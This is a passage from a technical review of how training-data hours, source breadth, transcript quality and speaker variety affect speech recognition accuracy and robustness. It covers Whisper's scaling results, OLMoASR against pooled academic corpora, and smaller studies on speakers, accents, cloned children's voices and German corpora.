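where H is the number of hours in the first column. It is within 0.7 points of the measured error at all six sizes. The second term halves whenever the hours double, while the 9.9 stays put however many hours there are. Choosing 9.9 because it is the last result would be circular, but the smaller samples point to the same number. A curve that closes a fixed share of the remaining gap with each doubling, fitted only to the results at 3,405, 13,621 and 54,486 hours, also levels off at 9.9%. Someone who had seen only the small samples could have predicted that the other 92% of the data would make little difference to English.

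### Undertraining or a ceiling

Radford and colleagues give two possible reasons for the flattening. The largest Whisper models may be undertrained for the amount of data they have, in which case longer training and larger networks would improve accuracy. Or speech recognition may be near the point where more data stops helping, with English already close to human accuracy. They say further analysis is needed to choose between the two.

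Their other results are evidence against undertraining, at least for English. With greedy decoding, the published medium model averages 12.3% error over the 14 English test sets. The large model has twice the parameters and averages 12.2%, and Large V2, which was trained for longer, averages 12.1%. Other languages did benefit from the longer training. On a set of audiobooks in eight languages, Large V2 cut the average error in the seven languages other than English from 8.7% to 7.4%, while the English error went from 6.3% to 6.2%.

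The idea of a ceiling near human accuracy also has a problem. Human transcribers were only slightly better than Whisper on the Kincaid46 recordings, but some of the usual English test sets clearly leave room for improvement. Whisper's medium model has error rates of 14.0% on Switchboard and 16.4% on CallHome, compared with 8.2% and 11.3% for Nvidia's model, which probably had phone calls in its training data. Nvidia's model may have learned some of the transcribers' conventions along with the speech, but a recognizer could still avoid at least some of Whisper's errors on those calls.

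The flattening is better described as a limit of this mixture of audio. Another 680,000 hours drawn in the same proportions would probably improve English accuracy very little, but a different mixture might help more, even without extra hours.

### What the samples hold constant

If the researchers drew the samples at random, each kind of recording kept about the same share of the total at every size. The experiment therefore comes closer to varying hours alone than any comparison between corpora. But smaller samples contain less speech from rare conditions. If one hour in 10,000 is speech recorded in a moving tractor, the full dataset has about 68 hours of it and the smallest sample about 20 minutes. Smaller samples also have fewer speakers, so part of the improvement between 3,405 and 13,621 hours could come from new voices and rooms.

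The small-sample results may also overstate how much the number of hours matters. Whisper was originally trained without augmentation, an approach better suited to a huge dataset than to training a 769-million-parameter network on about 2,200 hours of English. Added noise or masking, or a smaller network, might have lowered the 30.5% without any new audio. Because of early stopping, the amount of training also changed along with the data. Ngo and colleagues varied the hours of their own web data while holding the total amount of training constant, and they also found diminishing returns.

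If the 12 zero-shot tests count as out-of-domain for web audio, the drop in average word error rate from 30.5% to 9.9% is a 20.6-point gain in relative robustness. The paper doesn't give the test-clean scores needed to tell whether effective robustness also grows with hours of training data. Speech recognizers might behave like the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues trained on reduced data, which stayed on the trend line. In that case, more hours would lower error on every test, but the recognizer would be no more robust than its test-clean score predicts.

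A rough comparison with LibriSpeech models is still possible. The paper doesn't name the 12 test sets, but the published results for the medium model narrow them down. If they come from the usual 14, the model's average can be as low as 9.9% only if the distant-microphone AMI set is excluded, and excluding both AMI sets gives exactly 9.9%. On the remaining 12, which include the two LibriSpeech sets, the wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on LibriSpeech averages about 23%, and Facebook's s2t-large, also trained only on LibriSpeech, averages about 31%.

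The medium Whisper model trained on 3,405 hours of web audio had an average word error rate of 30.5%, about the same as s2t-large and worse than wav2vec 2.0. Two of the 12 test sets favour the LibriSpeech models, and wav2vec 2.0 had a round of pre-training that Whisper did not. Even so, the result only weakly supports the idea that a broad mixture makes a recognizer accurate on unfamiliar speech however small the mixture is. With 6,811 hours, Whisper did better than both.

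A larger network can also make up for fewer hours of training audio. By the same calculation, Whisper tiny, trained on the full dataset, has an average word error rate of about 21% on these sets, and the medium network did slightly better with 1% of the data.

### More hours in other languages

English is the exception in Whisper's data. In a single Whisper model, Radford and colleagues compared languages, plotting the error on FLEURS against the hours of transcribed training speech in each language, with both on logarithmic scales. The squared correlation was 0.83, and the slope of the fitted line implies that WER halves for every 16-fold increase in hours. This is equivalent to

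WER ∝ H^(−1/4)

since 16 to the power of −1/4 is one half. Each doubling of the hours then cuts the error by about 16% in relative terms.

The English results don't follow this rule. As the training data grew 16-fold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, the English error fell by well over half, from 30.5% to 10.9%. For the remaining 12.5-fold increase, the rule predicts a fall to 5.8%, but the error fell only to 9.9%.

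The multilingual error in the table above also fell faster than the rule, by about 20% in relative terms with each doubling of the data up to 54,486 hours. At that rate, the full dataset would have brought the error down to about 16%, but the actual figure was 29.2%. The final increase in data still reduced the multilingual error by 7.2 points, compared with 1.0 for English.

The amount of audio per language probably explains much of the contrast. Most languages have less than 1,000 hours in the full dataset, while even the smallest sample had roughly 2,200 hours of English. More audio would therefore still help most other languages a good deal, and Radford and colleagues recommend collecting it.

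The regression compares different languages, and nobody varied the hours of one language and measured the change in its error. A language with more audio on the web probably also has more speakers, topics and recording conditions there, so hours and breadth rise together. Several languages with much worse results than their hours predict, including Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean, have their own scripts and are linguistically distant from the Indo-European languages that dominate the data. Radford and colleagues suggest that such languages may gain less from the rest of the training set, that Whisper's way of splitting text into fragments may suit them badly, or that their data may differ in quality.

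At the top of the range, the number of training hours also stops predicting which languages have the lowest error. Large V2 has 4.2% error on the English part of FLEURS, 4.0% on the Italian and 3.0% on the Spanish, even though all the languages other than English together have only 117,000 hours of transcribed speech, about a quarter of the English total. The comparison is loose because regular spelling may help in Spanish and Italian, and the text-cleaning rules differ between English and other languages.

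Mislabelled audio can also make the count of hours for a language wrong. For translation into English, the squared correlation between hours and quality was only 0.24. Welsh was one of the outliers. Its translations were poor even though it appeared to have 9,000 hours of speech, more than French, Spanish or Russian. Most of it was English audio with English captions that the language-identification program had labelled as Welsh.

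### Five million hours

Later versions of Whisper give a rough check on the effect of training on more than 680,000 hours. According to OpenAI's model card for large-v3 (*Whisper*), that version was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed, more than seven times the original dataset. The network is nearly the same, except that its spectrogram has 128 frequency bands instead of 80 and it has a label for Cantonese.

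Ngo and colleagues tested the three large versions and the faster turbo version on the same 14 English sets, using greedy decoding. The table gives the average, the results on some individual sets, and the average over seven sets of long recordings.

| Test | large-v1 | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 sets | 12.2 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
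| CallHome | 15.8 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| CORAAL | 19.4 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| VoxPopuli (English) | 7.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Average of 7 long-recording sets | 10.4 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

Large-v3, trained on more than seven times the audio, lowered the average by 0.4 points, a relative reduction of about 3%. OpenAI reports that it makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. English improved less, as expected from the data-size experiment.

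Radford and colleagues tried to keep machine-made transcripts out of the first Whisper's training data, but OpenAI deliberately added audio with such transcripts for large-v3. This audio can bring new voices and rooms, but where large-v2 misheard a word, large-v3 is trained on the mistake. The 5 million hours are therefore not equivalent to 5 million hours with human transcripts, and the model card does not break them down by language. The increase is about 1.5-fold if only the weakly labelled audio is counted.

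Large-v3 did better than large-v2 on 11 of the 14 sets and worse on CORAAL, CHiME-6 and VoxPopuli. On VoxPopuli, which contains speeches from the European Parliament, the error rose from 7.3% to 9.5%. Changes of this size can occur without new data. Between large-v1 and large-v2, which were trained on the same audio, the error fell by 3.2 points on CORAAL and rose by 1.8 points on CallHome, but stayed at 7.3% on VoxPopuli.

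The turbo version suggests that the network also affects error. OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* describes it as large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32, followed by fine-tuning. Its average error is back at the level of large-v2, and its VoxPopuli error is 12.2%. Cutting down the decoder thus raised English error by about as much as the additional millions of hours of training audio had lowered it.

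Large-v3's largest gains over large-v2 were on LibriSpeech, where its error fell by a quarter on both test-clean and test-other. Its average error on the other 12 sets fell only from 13.4% to 13.2%. The trend line for LibriSpeech models predicts that such an improvement on test-clean would come with a much larger gain on other sets, so large-v3 has less effective robustness than large-v2, although it is more accurate overall.

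## OLMoASR: web audio against academic corpora at equal hours

Each new version of Whisper changed several things at once, and OpenAI kept the training data private, so outside researchers could not vary one property of the data at a time. OLMoASR, which Ngo and colleagues released in August 2025, makes such experiments possible. Its models use Whisper's architecture but are trained on a web collection that anyone can download and filter differently. Ai2, the nonprofit research institute behind the project, kept the architecture, training recipe and tokenizer constant across its experiments, so Ngo and colleagues could train one copy of the network on web audio and another on pooled academic corpora, with equal amounts of training.

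### Three million hours, cut to one million

According to its card, Ai2's *OLMoASR-Pool* began as a list of 18.8 million recordings lasting about 3.4 million hours. About 3 million hours and 17 million transcripts remained after downloading, so the average recording lasts a little over ten minutes. The identifiers on the list have YouTube's format, which suggests that most of the recordings come from there. The audio includes news, podcasts, speeches, interviews, commentary, crowds and outdoor recordings. *YODAS v3* (2026), a paper on another web corpus, estimates that nearly all open speech corpora together held a little over 1 million hours in late 2024.

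Ngo and colleagues then filtered the pool down to about 1 million hours of English. Much as OpenAI had done for Whisper, they removed recordings whose transcripts were in a different language from the speech, and transcripts that looked machine-made. They also compared each transcript with an automatic one for the same audio and discarded it if the two differed too much.

This last filter could make the data less diverse. Automatic recognizers make more mistakes on strong accents and noisy recordings, so some correct transcripts of difficult speech will look wrong and be removed. The card for Ai2's *OLMoASR-Mix*, the filtered set, still lists a variety of accents and recording setups, but doesn't give the share of each.

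The researchers also removed near-duplicate transcripts, which would otherwise inflate the count of hours. They broke each transcript into overlapping runs of five word fragments and defined the similarity s of two transcripts as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. Comparing all 17 million transcripts pair by pair would take far too long, so they gave each transcript 112 short numerical signatures, each of which matches between two transcripts with probability s. They sorted the signatures into 14 groups of eight and treated two transcripts as duplicates if all eight matched in any group. The chance of that is

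P(s) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 5% at s = 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. Only 505,000 transcripts, or 3%, went out this way.

To keep test material out of the training data, the OLMoASR team searched for runs of ten fragments from TED-LIUM and found them in 286 transcripts. They describe such a search only for TED-LIUM, but some of the other test sets, such as the segments of *The Late Show*, are also public web material and could have been in the training pool.

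### The same network on a different web collection

Ngo and colleagues trained the main models on 440,000 hours of the filtered set, almost exactly the amount of English in Whisper's data. The table compares average WER on the 14 usual English test sets and on seven sets of long recordings. The Whisper models are the English-only versions, except the largest, which is the multilingual large-v1.

| Size | Parameters (millions) | OLMoASR, 14 sets | Whisper, 14 sets | OLMoASR, long recordings | Whisper, long recordings |
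|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Base | 74 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Small | 244 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 769 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Large | 1,550 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Up to medium size, the averages for OLMoASR and Whisper on the 14 sets are within half a point of each other. Whisper's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI's private data, since another group got nearly the same result from a different large sample of the web.

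The averages don't show some differences between the two collections. At medium size, OLMoASR had lower error than Whisper on telephone calls (12.7% against 14.1% on Switchboard, and 14.3% against 16.2% on CallHome). Whisper had lower error on CHiME-6 at all five sizes, with 25.3% against 28.5% at medium. The network and the hours of English were about the same, so these gaps probably come from what each collection contains or from what each team's filters removed.

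### Measured against LibriSpeech models

The OLMoASR models did worse on test-clean than the best of the 11 LibriSpeech-trained baselines, but their average result across five out-of-domain sets (two from AMI, plus Common Voice, CHiME-6 and CORAAL) was better than that of any baseline.

The contrast is clearest for OLMoASR tiny. Its error on test-clean was 5.1%, compared with 1.8% for the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model, the best of the 11 baselines. On the five other sets, OLMoASR tiny averaged 35.1%, while the wav2vec 2.0 model, again the best baseline, averaged 38.6%. The largest OLMoASR models averaged about 23%.

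A logit line fitted to the published error rates of the 11 baselines predicts that the OLMoASR models would average between 50% and 65% on these sets, which gives them 27 to 34 points of effective robustness. However, the line fits loosely (r² = 0.44), and the result depends on the reference set, as it did for Whisper. With TED-LIUM as the reference, the line fits much better (r² = 0.92), but the effective robustness of the OLMoASR models falls to between −7 and +3 points. As before, this requires extrapolating the TED-LIUM line beyond the models used to fit it.

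*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, co-written by OLMoASR researcher Ludwig Schmidt, proposed predicting performance under distribution shift from two reference sets. Ngo and colleagues used only one for OLMoASR, test-clean. The two-set method was not feasible for Whisper but would be for OLMoASR. Researchers could hold back part of the web collection as the second reference set, then fit the plane using models trained on web audio, on academic corpora and on mixtures of the two.

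The OLMoASR paper also reports that its models have positive relative robustness over the LibriSpeech models. But none of the 11 baselines is OLMoASR's own network trained on LibriSpeech, so this isn't quite the measure that Taori and colleagues defined. The comparison with pooled academic corpora fits their definition much better.

### What the academic pool contains

The academic data came from OWSM, the Open Whisper-style Speech Model. Peng, Tian and colleagues pooled it from the training portions of more than 20 public corpora, as described in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023). The English part includes LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM, AMI, Common Voice, VoxPopuli, WSJ, GigaSpeech and telephone calls.

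That list makes the pool look more varied than it is. Between the first and second versions of OWSM, Peng and colleagues added three corpora, and the transcribed English grew from 22,000 to 67,000 hours. One of the three consists of translations and one is Chinese, so nearly all of the 45,000 new hours must come from the third, Multilingual LibriSpeech, which is another set of audiobooks. About 60% of the transcribed English in the final version, which totals 73,000 hours, is therefore read aloud from books.

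Ngo and colleagues put the English subset at 113,000 hours, but elsewhere in their paper they say OWSM has 73,000 hours of English. The difference equals the 40,000 hours of speech-translation data that Peng and colleagues list separately, so the larger figure may include it. If some of the translated recordings also appear in the transcribed data, the subset has fewer than 113,000 hours of distinct audio.

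### The comparison at equal hours

Ngo and colleagues trained the 244-million-parameter model on each source, matching the total hours of audio processed during training at three levels. They increased training on the academic pool by repeating the same 113,000 hours, and on the web data by drawing a larger sample that the model went through once.

| Hours processed | Academic pool | Web audio | Average WER on the 14 test sets |
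|---|---|---|---|
| 113,000 | 113,000 hours, once | 113,000 hours, once | Web-trained model lower |
| 226,000 | 113,000 hours, twice | 226,000 hours, once | Web-trained model lower |
| 452,000 | 113,000 hours, four times | 452,000 hours, once | Within 0.2 points of each other |

Only the smallest run matches web audio and academic corpora in both the hours of audio available and the hours processed, so it is the study's best test of data diversity. The web-trained model performed better in that run, even though the academic pool includes training data from most of the test corpora.

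The web model's lead shrank almost to nothing in the larger runs, even though it had two and then four times as much distinct audio. Ngo and colleagues attribute the small gap partly to the overlap between the academic pool and the test sets. Each repetition of the academic audio gives the network another chance to learn the vocabulary, recording conditions and spelling of those corpora, which helps on the benchmarks and perhaps nowhere else. A single pass may also be too little for a network of this size, so the academic model may have been catching up.

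CHiME-6 and CORAAL help separate these explanations because neither overlaps with the academic pool. Ngo and colleagues plotted each model's average error on the two sets against its error on test-clean. The web-trained models had lower average error than the three academic models, and lower than the trend through those three predicted.

The second result, the trend, is weaker than the first. It comes from one network at three stages of training, and its reference set is audiobooks, the kind of speech that dominates the academic pool. As with Whisper, that choice favours the web-trained models. The first result, the lower error, doesn't depend on a reference set, and it is a gain in relative robustness in the proper sense because only the data differed.

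The academic model was also trained on some speech similar to these tests. Its pool included telephone conversations and AMI meetings, some recorded with distant microphones, and both resemble CHiME-6 more than audiobooks do. The web collection includes interviews, the kind of speech that makes up CORAAL. The result favours web audio, but it can't separate the benefit of breadth from the benefit of having more speech that resembles the tests.

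Outside this experiment, Nvidia's Conformer-CTC, which was trained on a mixture of corpora, averaged 22.0% on CHiME-6 and CORAAL. This is slightly better than the 23.8% of the largest OLMoASR model, which was trained on 680,000 hours. A larger Nvidia model averaged 28.4%. A model trained on a mixture of corpora can evidently do well on both sets if its architecture is suitable, so the advantage of web audio may be smaller for some architectures than for Whisper's.

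### Recording length and other differences

Academic corpora usually consist of short clips cut from longer recordings. Peng and colleagues joined consecutive clips from the same talk into pieces of up to 30 seconds and padded the shorter pieces. Web recordings are uncut and include pauses, interruptions and changes of speaker.

Ngo and colleagues found that the web data's advantage was larger on long recordings than on short ones, and they think this is because the web audio is unsegmented. Peng and colleagues had already seen a weakness on long recordings in their own model, OWSM. On short clips of TED talks, OWSM had 4.8% error and Whisper medium 5.1%. On whole talks, which each model transcribed in 30-second pieces, OWSM had 9.2% and Whisper 3.8%. This part of the web data's advantage comes from the form of the recordings and has little to do with the variety of speakers or accents.

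Transcript style also differs between academic corpora. Some have punctuation and others are entirely in capitals, and the network learns to reproduce the style of each.

The runs were also short. OLMoASR's main models processed 524,288 batches of 512 clips, or about 2.2 million hours if each clip fills Whisper's 30-second window. The largest run in this comparison processed about a fifth as much, and the smallest about a twentieth. With longer training, the academic pool might have pulled ahead on the benchmarks it overlaps, and its disadvantage on CHiME-6 and CORAAL could have grown or shrunk.

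The released OLMoASR and OWSM models, which both teams trained for much longer, allow a rough comparison. The table shows the medium-sized models' results on the seven test sets for which Ngo and colleagues report OWSM's error. The OWSM model is version 3.1, which has a different encoder from Whisper's.

| Test set | OLMoASR medium | OWSM medium | Whisper medium, English-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
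| LibriSpeech test-other | 5.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| TED-LIUM | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| WSJ | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Switchboard | 12.7 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| VoxPopuli (English) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| FLEURS (English) | 4.4 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 6.2 | 7.1 | 6.2 |

(Ngo and colleagues print an average of 6.8% for OWSM, but the mean of its seven results is 7.1%.)

OWSM's pool includes training data from every corpus in the table, so all of these tests are in-domain for it. It clearly beat OLMoASR on LibriSpeech, tied or nearly tied on three sets, and lost on telephone calls and on FLEURS, where its error was twice as high. Including a corpus in the training pool seems to help little if that corpus is a tiny share of the total, at least without fine-tuning. OWSM had far more audiobooks than anything else, and it did best on audiobooks. It also had less English than OLMoASR and had to learn 150 other languages,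 so we can't tell from the table how much the mixture of English data mattered.

### From 50,000 hours to a million

If web audio does better because of its breadth, a small random sample of it should already do well, since the sample keeps nearly the same mix of sources. Ngo and colleagues trained the 74-million-parameter model on random samples of 50,000, 220,000, 440,000, 680,000 and 880,000 hours, and on the full million hours, keeping the total audio processed and the training settings constant. By the estimate above, the model went through the smallest sample about 45 times and the full set about twice.

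Raising the training hours 20-fold, from 50,000 to one million, lowered the average error by 2.1 points on the 14 usual test sets and by 0.6 points on long recordings. On the 14 sets, the error fell by 0.9 points between 50,000 and 220,000 hours, stayed roughly flat up to 880,000, and fell by another 1.5 points at one million. These two drops add up to 2.4 points, so if all the figures are right, the error must have risen by about 0.3 points between 220,000 and 880,000 hours.

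The last step added about 18% more data of the same kind, yet it improved the model more than the first fourfold increase had, and the second fourfold increase had done nothing. Ngo and colleagues don't explain this strange result. A likely reason is that two runs of the same recipe can differ by a point or so by chance. If so, the experiment is too noisy to distinguish a slow improvement from none, and the 0.2-point gap between web and academic data in the largest run is not a real difference.

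Whichever reading is right, the model trained on 50,000 hours came within about two points of the one trained on a million. At the pool's average length, 50,000 hours is still about 280,000 recordings, so the sample had lost very little breadth. Whisper's English results also improved little beyond about 50,000 hours.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that the results could also have flattened because the 74-million-parameter model is too small to benefit, or because the data needs more filtering or longer training. Their largest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, partly test the first explanation. Going from 440,000 to 680,000 hours lowered their average error on the 14 sets from 13.0% to 12.6% and left the error on long recordings about the same (11.4% and 11.5%). A model 20 times the size therefore also gained little from more audio, but the audio increased by only about half.

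### Cleaner transcripts as a rival explanation

Filtering reduced errors much more than adding hours did. When Ngo and colleagues filtered the tiny model's training data down to 57% of its hours, WER fell from 37.2% to 21.9%, a drop of 15.3 points. In another experiment, multiplying clean data by 20 lowered WER by 2.1 points. The two experiments used networks of different sizes, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. Ai2 describes data quality as "as important as scale", but these figures suggest that, if anything, it is more important.

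Hours from two web collections aren't comparable unless their transcripts are about equally good. A bad transcript wastes the audio and also trains the network on the wrong words.

Transcript quality can't explain why web-trained models are more robust than models trained on LibriSpeech, whose transcripts come from the text of the books and are cleaner than most web captions. Nor does it easily explain why the academic pool did worse on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, since researchers had prepared the pool's corpora for speech recognition. Filtering seems to let a recognizer benefit from the breadth of web audio, which otherwise comes with too many transcript errors to be useful. The published figures don't show whether filtering reduced error more on unfamiliar speech than on test-clean, so some or all of its benefit may be a general gain in accuracy.

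Transcript quality is a plausible explanation for performance differences among web collections, though. Ngo and colleagues also trained the three smallest OLMoASR sizes on the English part of YODAS, about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio with a mixture of manual and automatic captions, again matching the total audio processed. The models trained on OLMoASR's own filtered data had lower error at all three sizes, by up to 2.7 points.

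The filtered data had more distinct hours than YODAS, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the data-size experiment showed almost no improvement between 220,000 and 880,000 hours. Both collections appear to come from YouTube, so they should contain broadly similar kinds of speech, although YODAS takes only videos under a Creative Commons licence, which could make it narrower. The captions are therefore the most likely cause. Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM v4*, reported that YODAS had wrong language labels and transcripts that didn't line up with the audio, and they had to build a cleaning pipeline before they could use it to train OWSM.

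The newest release, *YODAS v3*, has more than a million hours of speech in many languages. For English, OLMoASR's results suggest that cleaning its transcripts would improve a recognizer more than the additional hours would.

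## Experiments that vary speakers, accents and sources separately from hours

Ngo and colleagues compared web audio with academic corpora using equal hours of each, but the two pools differed in speakers, accents, rooms, topics and speaking styles, so the comparison can't show which of these gave web audio its advantage. Smaller experiments can hold the hours fixed and change only one factor, such as the number of speakers or the mix of accents. However, a result that holds for 15 speakers may not hold for a hundred thousand.

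### Speakers, minutes and accents

Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct of these experiments, in three languages, for *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*. They started with MMS, a 300-million-parameter network that Meta had pre-trained on speech in many languages. They fine-tuned it on small sets of recordings by speakers who shared one accent, then tested it on other accents.

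The English training speakers were Americans reading audiobooks, and the test speakers' first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. For Spanish, the training speakers were Mexican and the test speakers came from four regions of Spain. For Mandarin, the training speakers came from Anhui province and the test speakers from seven other parts of China. Where there were enough speakers, the researchers trained three models, each on a different random selection of them.

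The paper reports that character error rate (CER), which is calculated like WER but with characters in place of words, correlated closely with WER (r = 0.92). The table shows CER on the unseen accents when the number of speakers increased but the total amount of audio stayed the same.

| Language | Total audio | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
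| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3 | 51.6 | 39.9 |

More speakers meant fewer errors in every language. In Mandarin, ten speakers with 10 minutes each (100 minutes in total) gave a substantially lower error than five speakers with 30 minutes each (150 minutes).

The Mandarin figures look dramatic partly because a recognizer trained on only 2.5 hours of Mandarin gets 40% to 60% of the characters wrong. Its results also varied a good deal from run to run (a standard deviation of 5.8 points with five speakers). In a separate experiment with at least 5 hours of Mandarin, adding speakers lowered the error only from 23.1% to 21.3%. Both figures are far below the 39.9% in the table, so with this little data, extra hours did more for Mandarin than extra speakers.

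Yong and colleagues also trained on up to 40 hours of English speech from a single American. With more hours, the error fell steadily on two test sets of speech in familiar accents but stayed at about 20% on the non-native speakers. Training on 15 Americans with 20 minutes each, an eighth as much audio, lowered that error to 15.7%. This separates the effect of hours from that of speaker variety more cleanly than any comparison between corpora, though no real corpus is limited to one speaker.

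Adding accents helped much less than adding speakers. Yong and colleagues kept the number of speakers and hours fixed and replaced some speakers with others who each had a different accent, until the training set contained five accents. This gave no gain in Mandarin. In English and Spanish, the error fell at first and then rose.

They call the result surprising, but the experiment added little accent diversity. Even with five accents in English, 16 of the 20 speakers were American, a proportion chosen to imitate real corpora, which one or two accents tend to dominate. The other four were native speakers with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand accents, none obviously closer to a Korean or Vietnamese accent than an American accent is. Adding a few accents of this kind doesn't make a recognizer less sensitive to accent in general. The experiment doesn't show whether adding accents more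 like the test accents would help. The English test set also had only six speakers, one per accent.

### Where extra speakers stop helping

In English and Spanish, the benefit of extra speakers was already levelling off at around 15 speakers. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) tested for the same effect with up to 2,087 speakers, all from LibriSpeech. In ordinary training on transcribed speech, adding speakers helped less once there were about 185.

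They then combined a small transcribed set with a larger untranscribed one, using either wav2vec 2.0 pre-training or self-training, in which a recognizer is trained on its own transcripts. The table gives WER on dev-other, LibriSpeech's harder development set, when the transcribed set contained 10 hours of speech.

| Untranscribed audio | Speakers in the transcribed 10 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | Self-training |
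|---|---|---|---|
| 108 hours, 260 speakers | 24 | 52.6 | 28.3 |
| 108 hours, 260 speakers | 251 | 48.9 | 23.0 |
| 108 hours, 2,087 speakers | 24 | 49.6 | 25.6 |
| 108 hours, 2,087 speakers | 251 | 46.5 | 21.5 |
| 430 hours, 1,040 speakers | 24 | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| 430 hours, 1,040 speakers | 251 | 21.7 | 16.8 |

For wav2vec 2.0, using eight times as many speakers in the untranscribed audio lowered the error by 2 to 3 points, while using four times as many hours cut it by more than half. Self-training depended more on the speakers in the transcribed set. Increasing their number from 24 to 251 lowered the error by 4 to 5 points, and 120 speakers were enough for nearly all of that gain. Each figure comes from a single run, and every test is in-domain, so the table shows how well a model recognizes new voices reading the same kind of book.

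LibriSpeech's training set has 2,338 speakers, well past the point where Berrebbi and colleagues saw the gains from adding speakers shrink. Yet models trained on all of it get more than a quarter of the words wrong on telephone calls, so a shortage of speakers is an unlikely reason for their brittleness. The training set lacks other kinds of variety, such as conversation, telephone audio and a wider vocabulary. Berrebbi and colleagues left accents, vocabulary and noise to future research. However, they measured the levelling-off on audiobooks, and it might come later on harder speech. Still, this explanation fits the result that a model trained on TED talks did better on online video than one trained on twice as many hours of LibriSpeech.

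### Cloned children's voices

Speech synthesis can also change the speakers while keeping the rest the same. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) used a program that imitates a voice from one clip of about four seconds. They took voices and sentences from a corpus of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures, generated 16,000 utterances, and fine-tuned Whisper small on them. They tested the model on real children's speech from the same corpus and from another in which pupils talk with a science tutor. The table gives the WER.

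| Cloned voices | Picture stories | Science tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 22.8 |
| 20 | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| 40 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| 80 | 17.0 | 21.3 |

On the matched test, 5 voices did about as well as 80, given the margins of error. On the tutoring corpus, going from 5 voices to 40 improved results by 1.8 points, and going to 80 brought no further improvement. This is what one would expect if voice diversity matters mainly out of domain.

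The gain is close to the noise, though. The 95% confidence intervals for 5 and 40 voices are only 0.1 points apart. The published tables also include what appears to be the same 80-voice setup three times, with 21.0%, 21.3% and 22.1% error on the tutoring corpus. If identical setups can differ by 1.1 points, a difference of 1.8 points is only weak evidence of a gain.

In another experiment, Goodarzi and colleagues fixed the number of voices at 80 and the number of utterances at 8,000, and varied how many voices read each sentence. The error on tutoring speech was 20.9% with one voice per sentence and 19.8% with eight, even though training with eight voices per sentence used far fewer different sentences. From this they draw their main conclusion, that training on the same words in several voices is the main reason the recognizer generalizes to the other corpus. The intervals around the two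 error rates overlap slightly, so the conclusion is stronger than the figures justify.

The text had a much larger effect, and matching the test's text mattered more than matching its voices. When cloned tutoring pupils read the story sentences, the fine-tuned model had 17.7% error on the story test. When cloned storytellers read the tutoring sentences, it had 24.5%, worse than with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 9.5 hours of real storytellers' recordings gave 8.8% error on the same test, about half that of the best cloned set, so 80 cloned voices are a poor substitute for real children.

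### Many voices or much text

An older German study comes closer to comparing whole corpora. In *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Agarwal and Zesch (2020) trained Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech recognizer on three corpora that differ in voices and text. Many speakers in the first two read the same sentences, so those corpora contain far fewer hours of distinct text than of speech.

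| Training corpus | Hours | Hours of distinct text | Voices | WER, own test set | WER, other two test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA-De | 184 | 7 | 179 | 14.9 | 79.3 and 79.7 |
| Common Voice (German) | 321 | 24 | 4,850 | 26.8 | 43.7 and 54.6 |
| M-AILABS | 233 | 233 | about 5 | 17.5 | 68.3 and 84.9 |

When each model was tested on its own corpus, the one trained on Common Voice did worst, but it was clearly best on the other corpora. Agarwal and Zesch read this as a sign that having many speakers matters more for robustness than having more distinct text. But Common Voice also had the most hours, and volunteers had recorded it on many different microphones. The model trained on TUDA-De, which had 179 speakers, did no better on other corpora than the one trained on M-AILABS, which had about five.

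The scores in the "own test set" column are also misleadingly low, because Agarwal and Zesch first split each corpus at random, as they suspect many researchers do. The same sentences could therefore appear in both training and testing. When they removed this overlap, the error rose from 14.9% to 66.9% on TUDA-De and from 26.8% to 43.9% on Common Voice. The Common Voice model's error on M-AILABS, a corpus of audiobooks and speeches, was 43.7%, so without the overlap the model did about as well there as on its own test set.

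M-AILABS has no repeated sentences, but its error rate rose from 17.8% to 72.1% when none of the test voices had appeared in training. When the training and test data shared neither voices nor sentences, error rates were nearly the same for TUDA-De (74.1%), which had 145 training voices but very little text, and M-AILABS (75.2%), which had three training voices and a great deal of text. Gender alone also had a large effect. A model trained only on men had 63.5% error on men and 87.4% on women reading the same sentences, and a model trained only on women had 55.2% on women and 88.3% on men.

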